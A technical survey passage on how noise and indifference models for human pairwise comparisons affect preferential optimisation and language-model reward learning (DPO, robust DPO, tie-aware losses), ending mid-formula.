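If the person may answer "the same", discarding those answers loses evidence that the two options are close. With σ = γ = 0.04, three such answers in a row are about 300 times as likely for a tie as for a gap of 0.12. Discarding them loses no information about which of two nearly equal options is better, because "the same" is equally likely whichever is ahead. However, an optimiser that discards them learns nothing from those comparisons and may keep repeating them.

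Discarding "no preference" answers also makes an even set of comparisons uneven, since this person states a preference for 48% of true ties but 92% of pairs with a gap of 0.12. Fechner's practice of counting each such answer as half a win for each option is better in this respect, and it gives the same average score as random guessing without the added noise. Erarslan and colleagues found in simulations that modelling indifference became critical once roughly a tenth of random pairs were indistinguishable.

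### Bias that more answers cannot remove

Guesses that favour one position mislead the optimiser more than random ones do. The person in the earlier example, with σ = γ = 0.04, picks the same position in 80% of undecided cases, which creates a false gap of 0.023 between equal products. If this person favours the second position and each new product comes second in its comparison, as with the extruder, each product in a run of 30 equally good ones would seem 0.023 better than the last. The final product would seem 0.67 better than the first, which is 17 times the threshold. The smoothness of the fitted curve would remove some of this drift, but the recommendation would still lean towards the latest products.

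Randomising the order turns such a bias into a change in the shape of the link function, since each option benefits half the time. Analysts can also add an order effect to the model, as *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) does for home advantage. In a chain where the new product always comes second, the model can separate this effect from real improvement only if the machine returns to an earlier setting. If the operator compares A with B and then B with A again, the true gaps cancel when added, leaving twice the bias.

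Other biases cannot be detected from the answers. Suppose an operator overrates dark products by 0.2 and must choose between a pale product with utility 1 and a dark one with utility 0.9. The operator answers just as someone would who truly values the dark product at 1.1. However many questions the operator answers, the optimiser picks the dark product and loses 0.1 in utility each time. Cumulative regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, whereas under a correct model it grows more slowly than T.

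Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how regret depends on the total amount of such error. In each round, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Every source may deviate from the correct answer probabilities, but its deviations over all T rounds add up to at most ω. Regret is measured as the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm has a regret of at most

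√(T/M) + ω,

and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of these two terms.

This argument shows where ω comes from. To hide an advantage of ε in the probability of winning, a source has to shift its answers by about ε in each round, so a budget of ω lasts for ω/ε rounds. The learner loses ε in each of those rounds, so its total loss is ω whatever the size of ε.

Extra sources reduce the random error but not the bias term, since in the worst case they all share the same bias. An ordinary optimistic algorithm that ignores the bias may have a regret of order ω√T, up to a maximum of T. With 10,000 rounds, 25 sources and ω = 50, an algorithm that accounts for the bias is guaranteed a regret of at most about 70, while the ordinary one can have a regret of about 5,000.

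The theorem helps mainly with biases that fade or occur rarely. If a judge's answer probabilities are always off by one percentage point, ω = 0.01T and the bound grows in proportion to T. Constant order effects and fixed tastes have the same effect on the bound because they also persist.

Di, He and Gu study deliberate sabotage. An adversary sees the chosen pair and the true answer, and may reverse up to C answers in total. For utilities that are linear in d features, their algorithm has a regret of order

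(d√T + dC)/m,

where m is the smallest slope of the link, and they prove a matching lower bound. The algorithm gives less weight to answers about pairs whose gap is still very uncertain. Such answers have the most influence on the fit, so a false one would do the most harm.

With three features and 10,000 rounds, the two terms are equal at 100 reversed answers, or 1%. If the adversary reverses 10% of the answers, the second term is ten times the first and grows in proportion to T. Random slips at the same rate, in comparisons between evenly matched options, would require 1.6 times as many answers. The damage therefore depends more on whether the errors are related to the options than on how many answers are wrong.

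The algorithm also needs an estimate of C, the number of reversed answers. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee is no better than regret proportional to T, and if it is too high, the bound grows with it. An estimate of about √T is a reasonable compromise because it leaves the order of the bound unchanged. For the logistic link, Di and colleagues remove m from the √T term but not from the term for reversed answers. An adversary can wait for a lopsided comparison, where a single reversed answer moves the fitted utilities furthest.

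### Can a small error be disastrous?

No model of people is exactly right, and even a nearly correct one can give very inaccurate utilities. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for a learner who watches a person act and picks the reward function with the highest likelihood. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, they construct a true pattern of behaviour that is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, in every situation and for every reward function. The observed actions are the most likely ones under this pattern, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of the largest possible value.

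The construction relies on continuous actions, such as steering angles, and changes the probability density only in extremely narrow spikes at the observed actions. The spikes contain almost no probability, so the divergence is tiny, but the likelihood of the data depends only on the density at those points. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's biases would have to match exactly the actions in the dataset.

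The trick does not carry over directly to pairwise answers. Two or three possible answers leave no room for a narrow spike, and a small divergence for a pair means that the model's win rate for that pair is nearly right. The inferred size of a large gap can still be far off, but the better option in such a pair is obvious. Pairs that the person never compares are a bigger risk, because small errors elsewhere can add up and put the two options in the wrong order, as they did for A and B.

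Hong and colleagues also give a condition, strong log-concavity, that prevents small errors in the model from causing large errors in the inferred reward. It requires the logarithm of each possible action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere at some minimum rate c. The likelihood then has a single sharp peak, and a small change in the model can move that peak only a short way. The expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the person's behaviour, so the bound tightens as the model improves. Roughly, the condition excludes people who come to prefer an option less as its reward rises. Even a simple navigation problem in the paper violates it.

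Pairwise comparisons do not fully meet the condition. The probability of an answer about A and D depends only on those two utilities, so it has no curvature with respect to the utility of B. The logistic link does curve with the gap between the two utilities, but this curvature almost vanishes when one option is far better. A Gaussian prior supplies some of the missing curvature, but it also pulls the estimates towards its mean.

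Skalse and Abate object that the result measures error by the difference between reward parameters. Doubling a reward function changes its parameters a great deal but leaves every decision the same, while two very small reward functions can have nearly equal parameters and opposite rankings. They instead measure error by how the reward function ranks policies, and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. If behaviour depends continuously on the reward function, as it does in the Boltzmann model, arbitrarily small disturbances in behaviour can produce a ranking that is not even roughly correct.

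But their measure does not account for the size of a preference. Someone who prefers A to B by 0.001 behaves almost exactly like someone who prefers B to A by 0.001, yet the measure treats them as complete opposites. An optimiser that confused the two would choose an option only 0.001 worse. Such near-ties do not matter to a laboratory that wants a good product rather than a perfect ranking. The errors it should guard against are consistent bias and promising options that are never compared with each other.

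## Measured effects of a wrong noise model

To measure how much utility a search loses when its noise model is wrong, researchers simulate a person whose errors they control, run an optimiser with a different noise model, and compare its recommendation with the known optimum. They use simulation because theory can show which errors change the recommended option, but not how much utility is lost after 30 questions.

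### Ignoring the threshold

Erarslan and colleagues ran two versions of their method, one that learned the indifference threshold γ from the answers and one that fixed it at zero. They also ran EUBO, restricted to proposing one new option per question. They ran each method 30 times on each of seven test functions, with 30 rounds per run. The functions' utilities range from 0 to 1. The table shows the mean inference regret for two values of the simulated judge's true threshold.

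| Function | EUBO, true γ = 0.04 | γ set to zero | γ learned | EUBO, true γ = 0.1 | γ set to zero | γ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Six-Hump Camelback | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| Bohachevsky | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Bukin6 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 | 0.182 | 0.266 | 0.184 |
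| Cross-in-Tray | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 | 0.198 | 0.218 | 0.152 |
| Ackley | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.238 | 0.122 |

When the true threshold γ was 0.04, learning γ instead of setting it to zero cut regret from 0.031 to 0.020 on Branin and from 0.163 to 0.093 on Ackley. When the true γ rose to 0.1, the version with γ set to zero got worse on every function. The version that learned γ hardly changed on Branin, Bohachevsky and Cross-in-Tray, and improved on Levy13, where its regret was an eighth of that with γ set to zero.

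All methods started each run from the same settings, which allowed run-by-run comparisons. At γ = 0.04, the gain from learning the threshold was statistically significant on six of the seven functions. On the seventh, Cross-in-Tray, the average gain was 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.070). Four of the six significant results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 and would not remain significant after correction for testing seven functions. However, the average gain was positive on all seven, which would happen about once in 128 times if learning the threshold made no difference.

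The judge would not always notice the gain. On Branin, Six-Hump, Bohachevsky and Levy13, both versions ended up less than 0.04 from the optimum on average, which is within the judge's threshold. On Branin, their average regrets differed by 0.011. A judge with σ = γ = 0.04 comparing two products that far apart would prefer the better one 30% of the time and the worse one 18% of the time, and would otherwise answer "the same". The noticeable losses are on Bukin6, Cross-in-Tray and Ackley. These functions have spiky landscapes, and the paper describes them as less typical of human utility than Branin, Six-Hump and Bohachevsky.

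### Where EUBO does as well or better

Learning a threshold does not help when the judge has none. Erarslan and colleagues varied the judge's threshold γ over a wide range on Branin and Levy13, and EUBO had the lowest regret on both at γ = 0. The learned threshold also no longer helped on Levy13 at γ = 0.4, where the judge answered "the same" 94% of the time.

The researchers also chose γ separately for each function so that it covered about 15% of random pairs. EUBO then did slightly better than the full method on Branin (0.018 against 0.020) and on Six-Hump (0.006 against 0.008). The γ for Six-Hump was only 0.010, a quarter of σ. With a threshold this small, a judge calls an exact tie "the same" only 14% of the time, so the model has few such answers to learn from. At γ = 0.1, EUBO also matched the full method on Bukin6.

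Without the threshold, the method's final recommendation is no better than EUBO's. At γ = 0.04, its regret was higher than EUBO's on four functions, equal on two and lower only on Branin. At γ = 0.1, it was higher on all seven. However, the method ranked random pairs of settings more accurately than EUBO on every function at both thresholds, because its questions covered more of the space.

The full method's lead over EUBO was largest on Alpine1, a harder problem with 12 settings. Between 30 and 100 rounds, EUBO's regret fell only from 0.262 to 0.214, while the full method's fell from 0.158 to 0.022.

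### A better model or a better answer?

These comparisons are flawed because the full method's lead combines the benefit of a better noise model with the benefit of more informative answers. Only the full method was told when the judge was undecided. EUBO can only process "first" or "second", so whenever the simulated judge perceived a gap smaller than γ, the program picked one at random and reported it as a preference. The method by Xu and colleagues received random answers in the same way. The version with γ set to zero presumably did too, since its model gives "the same" a probability of zero.

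The answer format alone could produce a large effect. Even when σ and γ are known, measuring a very small utility gap takes about twice as many coin-tossed answers as three-outcome answers if σ and γ are both 0.04, and 13 times as many if γ rises to 0.1. The full method's advantage should therefore grow with γ even if every method has a correct noise model.

One more version of the method would separate the two effects. It would receive the coin-tossed answers but use a likelihood that allows for them:

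P(first) = P(better) + ½ P(the same).

Comparing this version with the one that sets γ to zero would measure how much regret the wrong noise model adds, because both would receive the same kind of answer. Comparing this version with the full method would measure how much the third answer reduces regret.

The wrong model would probably do little harm at γ = 0.04. A judge with σ = γ = 0.04 who guesses when undecided makes almost the same choices as a judge with σ = 0.05 and no threshold, so the main error in the model without a threshold is setting σ to 0.04. The wrong model might do more harm at γ = 0.1. With σ still at 0.04, the judge picks the better option 59% of the time at a gap of 0.05 and 98% of the time at a gap of 0.2. A probit curve that gives 98% at a gap of 0.2 gives 70% at a gap of 0.05, so no value of σ fits both rates.

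It is unclear whether a laboratory that already lets its operators answer "the same" also needs a model with a threshold. Researchers could test this by giving the three-outcome answers to a plain probit model that counts each "the same" as half a win for each option. But more informative answers do not guarantee a good search, since the UCB rules received them and still did no better than EUBO.

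### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

Erarslan and colleagues also reran all seven functions with the assumed σ at a quarter of its default and at four times the default. None of the changes in regret was statistically significant (p-values from 0.245 to 0.716). On Branin, for instance, regret was 0.022 with the small σ, 0.020 with the default and 0.019 with the large one.

On Ackley, regret rose from 0.093 with the default σ to 0.115 with the large σ, an increase of 24%. If the runs are treated as unpaired, the 95% confidence interval for this change is about −0.004 to 0.048, so the data are compatible with both no increase in regret and an increase of about half. The paper concludes that the method is relatively robust to σ over this range, but a non-significant difference is not evidence that the two settings perform equally well.

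To show equivalence, researchers have to set a limit in advance on how large a difference can be without mattering, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. On Ackley, a limit of 10% of the default regret would require about 500 runs per setting instead of 30.

There is still good reason to expect a small effect, because a wrong σ mostly rescales the fitted utilities, and the fit could largely compensate by changing γ and the lengthscales. Regret measures only the quality of the recommendation, so a wrong σ could make the model's predictive uncertainty far too small or far too large without affecting regret.

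In another test, the researchers made the judge noisier and left the rest of the set-up unchanged. Averaged over the noise levels, the full method's regret was 42% lower than EUBO's on Branin, 70% lower on Bohachevsky and 21% lower on Six-Hump. EUBO again had to use coin tosses, so the test does not show how much assuming too little noise increased the full method's regret.

*DT-PBO* (2025) includes a similar noise sweep for a method that replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree. The tree divides the space of settings into regions and gives each region a single utility, so that people can see why one option is ranked above another. The noise in the simulated answers was proportional to the median utility gap between random pairs. At a noise level of 1, the simulated judge picks the better of two options with that median gap 84% of the time. After 200 questions in noisy conditions,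 the tree did at least as well as two Gaussian process methods on seven of eight functions. The exception was Hartmann, a smooth function with six settings.

The tree's assumed noise level, σ, was fixed at half the prior standard deviation of the utilities throughout the sweep. No version of the tree was given the true noise level, so the sweep compares methods under noise but does not measure the loss from a wrong assumption.

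A separate test in *DT-PBO* comes closer, because it varies the assumed ratio of noise to prior variance. The paper calls the method largely insensitive to this ratio, because the differences in regret were small and the error bars overlapped. But these bars show the standard deviation between runs, not the uncertainty of the mean. With 20 runs per setting, two means one standard deviation apart would have heavily overlapping bars but still differ significantly (p ≈ 0.003).

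### Assuming the wrong shape of noise

Erarslan and colleagues also tested a judge whose errors had a Gumbel distribution, so the answers followed a logistic link while the fitted model still assumed a probit one. The full method's regret rose slightly on most of the seven functions, for example from 0.020 to 0.023 on Branin and from 0.093 to 0.101 on Ackley. Its accuracy in ranking random pairs fell by three to six percentage points on all seven, but its regret was still lower than qEUBO's on every function.

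This is reassuring, but the researchers may have changed the amount of noise as well as its shape, because they took the new noise level from the qEUBO experiments. A cleaner test would match the two judges' accuracy at small gaps and fit both a probit and a logistic model to the same answers.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors from a wrong noise distribution. Its method estimates utilities without assuming a particular distribution, but it needs a measured quantity that shifts the comparisons and varies over a wide range. For an optimiser, this could be a cash bonus of random size attached to one of the two options. The size of the bonus needed to reverse a choice shows how large the utility gap is, whatever the shape of the noise.

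The simulation used 101 items, with one comparison for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model that included the measured quantity was also fitted. This model assumes standard logistic noise (standard deviation 1.81). The table shows the Bradley–Terry model's average error for two items, as a percentage of their true utilities of 0.23 and 0.46.

| True noise | Item 25 | Item 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | +38% | +36% |
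| Logistic, standard deviation 1 | +42% | +45% |
| Mixture of two normals, standard deviation 1 | +50% | +47% |
| Standard logistic, as assumed | −5% | +3% |

Most of this error comes from assuming the wrong noise scale. When the true noise is logistic with standard deviation 1, the model has the right noise shape but the wrong scale, and its error is larger than with normal noise. Normally, the wrong scale would multiply every utility by 1.81 and leave the ranking unchanged. Here the model also fixed the effect of the measured quantity at its true value of 1, so the utilities could not rescale fully. For small gaps, fixing both scales should produce an overshoot of about 41%, close to the 42% and 45% in the simulation. If the model had estimated the effect of the measured quantity, the analyst could have divided the utilities by it and removed the error.

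With the mixture, lopsided noise adds to the error by giving the higher-numbered item a slight advantage in every comparison, like an order effect. This accounts for about ten percentage points of the overshoot. In every row with the wrong noise, the two items have similar percentages, as expected if the utilities were mainly in the wrong units.

The paper also found that the Bradley–Terry model correctly estimated the effects of two other covariates even when its noise assumption was wrong. This offers limited reassurance because, in the simulation, the measured quantity depended on these covariates in a way that exactly cancelled their direct effects. Their total effect was therefore zero, which a change of units cannot alter.

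The flexible method was less accurate than the Bradley–Terry fit when the noise was standard logistic, underestimating the two items by 19% and 15%. Its estimates also varied widely. With normal noise, the standard deviation of a single item's estimate was about 0.28 even after 5,050 comparisons, larger than any of the average errors in the table.

### Treating biased people as noisy

Two early studies examined people whose errors follow a pattern. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and over-optimism. These simulated people demonstrated behaviour rather than comparing options. A learner observed up to 30 actions by one person and had to infer which of 64 possible reward functions that person had.

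Treating biased people as rational but noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the probability it gave to the true reward function. If a learner starts by giving all 64 reward functions an equal chance, the true one has a probability of 1.6%. If it then misreads biased behaviour and lowers this to 1%, it does worse than a learner that saw no behaviour. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed only noise.

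When the learner had the correct model, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. For example, a rational driver may merge the same way however much they value speed, but a short-sighted driver who values speed will try to overtake. Occasional errors in comparisons are similarly informative because they reveal the size of the utility gaps. This may also partly explain why Erarslan and colleagues' method often had lower regret when the judge had a threshold than when γ was zero.

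In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested how far a single noise parameter can make up for such biases. Their simulated people had preferences over routes through a grid of coloured tiles. The learner saw five pieces of feedback and used a default β of 1, a β fitted to 20 earlier answers, or the true β. When people were noisier than the default assumed, the default led to much higher regret, while the fitted β did almost as well as the true one. When people were less noisy than assumed, the default gave less accurate reward estimates but hardly increased regret.

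Fitting β also helped with some biases that are not noise. Regret ranged from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for random behaviour. For people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with over-optimistic people, and at extreme levels of optimism all reward functions explained their behaviour about equally badly.

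These results concern demonstrations, which require planning, so they may overstate the problem for comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges what will happen next plans badly, but can still compare two complete routes. In their simulations of comparisons by short-sighted people, fitting β substantially reduced regret, but only over a narrow range of short-sightedness.

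Ghosal and colleagues also varied the β used to choose questions separately from the β used to interpret answers. Using the right β to choose questions was especially important when comparisons were ten times as reliable as the default assumed and demonstrations only a tenth as reliable, because the default made the learner undervalue comparisons. The β used to interpret answers had a significant effect when the default overestimated the reliability of every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable type.

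### Evidence from real people

Only one of these experiments measured the effect of the noise model using real people's comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, or 175 comparisons in total. Fitting β improved the results from demonstrations, which people had to give through a deliberately awkward interface. It helped most when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback. With comparisons alone it made little difference, because people answered almost perfectly.

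That result probably does not carry over to perceptual judgements. The researchers told participants which rewards to pursue, so each comparison required working out which route collected more reward. Errors are much more likely when people have to detect a small difference in taste or texture.

The other real data do not show how a wrong noise model affects learning from noisy human comparisons. The three extruder operators used only the full method, so their results cannot be compared with results from a different noise model. *DT-PBO* uses real preferences for sushi, but derives the comparisons from each person's complete ranking, so a person's answers never contradict each other. Song and colleagues' real data are the results of 1,230 basketball games, not people's preferences.

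Without making any new products, researchers could fit two models to the extruder data, one with a threshold and one that counts "the same" as half a win for each product, and test how well each predicts answers left out of the fit. The three operators gave 87 answers, at most 12 of them "the same", so only a large difference between the models would show up. A convincing test would need many more people, each of whom would also directly compare the products the two models recommend.

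## Noise models in training language models on human comparisons

Developers train language models on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, whereas an extruder operator answers about 30 questions. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains more than 160,000 comparisons. The usual noise model is the logistic link, with the same β for every pair and labeller.

### Where the link enters the loss

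A standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for each response, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

−log s(r(winner) − r(loser)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

This is the negative log-likelihood of the answer under the logistic link with β = 1.

Developers then train the language model itself, called the policy, to maximise its average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting model, called the reference policy. (Most papers write β for τ, but τ is the weight of a penalty and has nothing to do with human error.) The best policy gives response y the probability

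π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this expression into the reward model's loss. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z cancels:

−log s(τ log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − τ log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption about human error.

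A wrong β doesn't change the order of the responses, but it affects how far the policy moves from the reference. If the labellers' true β is 2, the fitted reward gaps are twice the true ones, and the policy moves as if τ were half as large. Developers who tune τ by trial may compensate for this without noticing.

The loss depends on which response won, but not on how clearly it won. Suppose one labeller finds A far better than B, while another can hardly choose between C and D and picks C. If the fitted reward gap is zero for both pairs, the loss pushes both gaps up equally. Asking about each pair many times would correct this, because about half of the answers about C and D would push the other way. If each pair has only one answer, the correction has to come from similar pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated videos, notes that the plain logistic loss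 often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps.

### How often labellers agree

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. They agreed more about law and regulation than about the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between people. In *SocialArena* (2026), which allowed four answers, all three labellers agreed on 39% of samples and exactly two agreed on 53%. Any two labellers therefore agreed 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers.

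The study of expert judgements treats the 71.4% agreement rate between two experts as a practical upper bound on how accurately a model can predict the experts' labels. That bound holds only in the extreme case where experts choose at random on 57% of pairs and always agree on the rest. If each expert instead had an 83% chance of picking the favourite in every pair, two experts would still agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the favourite would match a given expert 83% of the time.

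Some disagreement arises because individuals are inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons (95% confidence interval roughly 57% to 78%). Someone with an 80% chance of picking their favourite each time would be this consistent. The "slightly better" answers were the unreliable ones, as a model of perceptual noise predicts. The researchers tested reward models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found many cases in two datasets where one person's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points.

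Other disagreements reflect differences in what people want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and attributed most disagreements to factors such as unclear tasks and response style, not simple noise. To separate noise from taste, researchers need repeated answers from the same people as well as answers from different people. Suppose people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, but two people agree only 70% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes and the same noise, two people would also agree 90% of the time, so the 20-point gap must come from differences between people.

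The logistic loss cannot distinguish disagreement between labellers from a weak preference that they all share. If 60% of labellers firmly want short answers and 40% firmly want long ones, the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in favour of short answers, the same as if every labeller slightly preferred short answers and chose them 60% of the time. Response times could help distinguish these cases, but only under the assumptions of the drift-diffusion model.

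### An indifference threshold in the reward loss

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) replaces the logistic link with Rao and Kupper's model, which includes "the same" as a possible answer. The model's parameter θ equals exp(γ) when β = 1, where γ is the threshold, so θ = 1 means no threshold and θ = 5 means a threshold of 1.61. The loss is the negative log probability of the labeller's answer.

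They also work out what happens if labellers have a threshold but must choose, and guess at random when they notice no difference. A logistic fit then underestimates every gap Δ:

fitted gap = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))].

| True gap | Fitted gap, θ = 5 | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 65% |
| 4 | 3.08 | 77% |

Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so a single reward per response cannot match all the answers. It could if every gap shrank by the same factor, because only the units would change. If A is 1 better than B and B is 1 better than C, the formula gives gaps of 0.58 for each of those pairs, which add up to 1.16, but a gap of 1.30 for A and C. The formula is therefore exact only if comparisons do not overlap in this way.

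Because few datasets include ties, the paper proposes a correction for forced choices. It calculates the bias from the current fitted gap and subtracts it before applying the logistic loss. As described, this appears to work in the wrong direction. The bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it makes the gap inside the loss larger, and the reward model then matches the answers with an even smaller gap. With θ = 5, a true gap of 1 would be fitted as 0.33, instead of 0.58 without the correction. A consistent correction would use the earlier likelihood for forced choices with random guesses.

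With θ = 5, the correction nevertheless raised the share of test pairs that a 160-million-parameter model ranked correctly to 60%, from 53% with plain DPO. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so removing a bias in the size of the reward gaps should not directly change it. The correction may have helped by focusing training on pairs that the model still ranked wrongly.

To test the tie-aware loss, Liu and colleagues had two language models decide which HH-RLHF pairs were tied. One found 847 ties (about 0.5% of the dataset) and the other found 3,553 (about 2%). The tie-aware version beat plain DPO more often when the training set contained more of these pairs, with language models also judging the results. However, Liu and colleagues kept θ = 5, which implies that a labeller calls 67% of exact ties and 38% of pairs with a gap of 2 "the same". For only 2% of pairs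 to be ties, the typical gap would have to be about 5.5. The threshold therefore served as a tuning parameter rather than an estimate of the differences people notice. *Reward Lightning* also fixes θ at 5 in advance.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a fixed fraction ε of answers flip at random, whatever the pair. Let L be the loss for the recorded answer and L′ the loss for the opposite answer. The aim is to find weights a and b such that aL + bL′ equals, on average, the loss for the answer before any flip:

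(1 − ε)a + εb = 1,

εa + (1 − ε)b = 0.

Solving these two equations gives the robust DPO loss:

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

If the true flip rate is ε but the developer assumes e, a response that should win with probability p has a fitted win rate of

1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e).

The table shows the fitted win rates when 10% of answers flip.

| Assumed flip rate | True win rate 60% | True win rate 80% |
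|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 74% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 63% | 90% |
| 25% | 66% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | no finite fit |

Underestimating the rate makes the gaps too small, while overestimating it exaggerates them, especially the large ones. In the last row, the formula gives 110% for the second response, so training keeps increasing its reward. The better response stays ahead in every case, but the policy also depends on the size of the gaps. Underestimating the rate is therefore safer than overestimating it.

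Even with the correct noise rate, the robust loss has no minimum when a pair has only one answer. The theory avoids this problem by assuming limits on the model's parameters. But a flexible network can come close to memorising the answers, so in practice the method probably depends on stopping training early enough.

There are two other ways to use a flip rate ε. Conservative DPO replaces each label with a weighted mixture of the two possible labels, which gives the loss (1 − ε)L + εL′. The flip likelihood instead puts the possibility of a flip inside the logarithm, which gives −log[(1 − ε)s(Δ) + εs(−Δ)]. The table shows how strongly one label pushes up the recorded winner's gap when ε = 10%, depending on the probability that the model gave that response of being better.

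| Loss | Model gave 5% | Model gave 50% | Model gave 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

If the model is right to give the recorded answer a probability of 5%, there is a 68% chance that the answer was flipped. Robust DPO makes its largest updates on answers like this and relies on correct answers elsewhere to compensate, whereas the flip likelihood largely discounts them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average flip-likelihood loss differs from the loss on clean answers. But the two losses have the same minimum if the assumed flip rate is correct, and a wrong rate distorts the flip likelihood's minimum in the same way as robust DPO's.

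In the main experiment on robust DPO, a language model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. Robust DPO achieved an average reward of 0.99, as high as DPO trained on clean data, while plain DPO reached 0.88 on the flipped data. The researchers had first removed all pairs with a reward gap below 0.1, the ones people would find hardest to judge. On HH-RLHF, where the true flip rate is unknown, they tried four values for it and chose 10%.

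A constant flip rate is a suitable model of random slips, but it should not also account for errors on near-ties, because the logistic link already predicts them. For example, at a gap of 0.2, a labeller with β = 1 picks the worse response 45% of the time without any flips.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the flip likelihood but predict a separate flip rate, ε, for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how improbable their wording is under the policy, and their estimated rewards. If the predicted ε exceeds 50%, training favours the response that the labeller rejected. This flexibility creates an ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and replacing every ε with 1 − ε leaves the likelihood unchanged. To choose between the two solutions, the method has to rely on what the language model has already learned.

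As in low-dimensional optimisation, flipped answers do more harm when the chance of a flip depends on the responses being compared than when flips are random. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), response-dependent flips moved DPO's estimate away from the true direction of preference. Giving suspicious answers less weight reduced the error in the estimated direction only from 0.591 to 0.566, even though the researchers tuned the method on clean answers. Another DPO variant, in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), has an extra parameter that may also need tuning for each application.

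### Learning a policy without assuming a link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, allows the link to be any increasing curve F from 0 to 1. The target is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed KL budget. For some τ, this policy has the form given earlier, so r(y) equals τh(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where h(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Subtracting the rewards of two responses gives

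P(y₁ beats y₀) = F(τ(h(y₁) − h(y₀))) = G(h(y₁) − h(y₀)).

The answer depends on the prompt and the responses only through a single number, the index h(y₁) − h(y₀), which can be computed from the policy. Econometricians call this a single-index model. The unknown curve G absorbs τ, and training searches for a policy whose index explains the answers through some increasing curve.

A policy with a distorted index might explain the answers equally well if G could compensate. The method rules this out by requiring the gap between the first and third responses to equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. This requires comparisons among at least three responses to a prompt and enough variety in the gaps. Only a common scale is then left undetermined, and the KL budget fixes it. The earlier four-option example has no such loop of comparisons, so this method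 could not determine whether A or B is better there either.

Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy:

- Profiling finds the best increasing curve G for each candidate policy.
- Orthogonalisation estimates the win rate near each index value by local averaging. Small errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- Ranking avoids estimating G by comparing the indices of different pairs.

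Under the paper's assumptions, profiling, orthogonalisation and ranking all converge to the best policy whatever the link function. The theorem for profiling gives no rate of convergence. For simple policy classes, the error of orthogonalisation shrinks as √(log n / n) with n comparisons, and this rate is no slower when the link function is unknown. For one richer class, halving the error bound takes about 16 times as much data with orthogonalisation and about 4,000 times as much with ranking.

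The experiments use the link

½ s(4(Δ − c)) + ½ s(4(Δ + c)),

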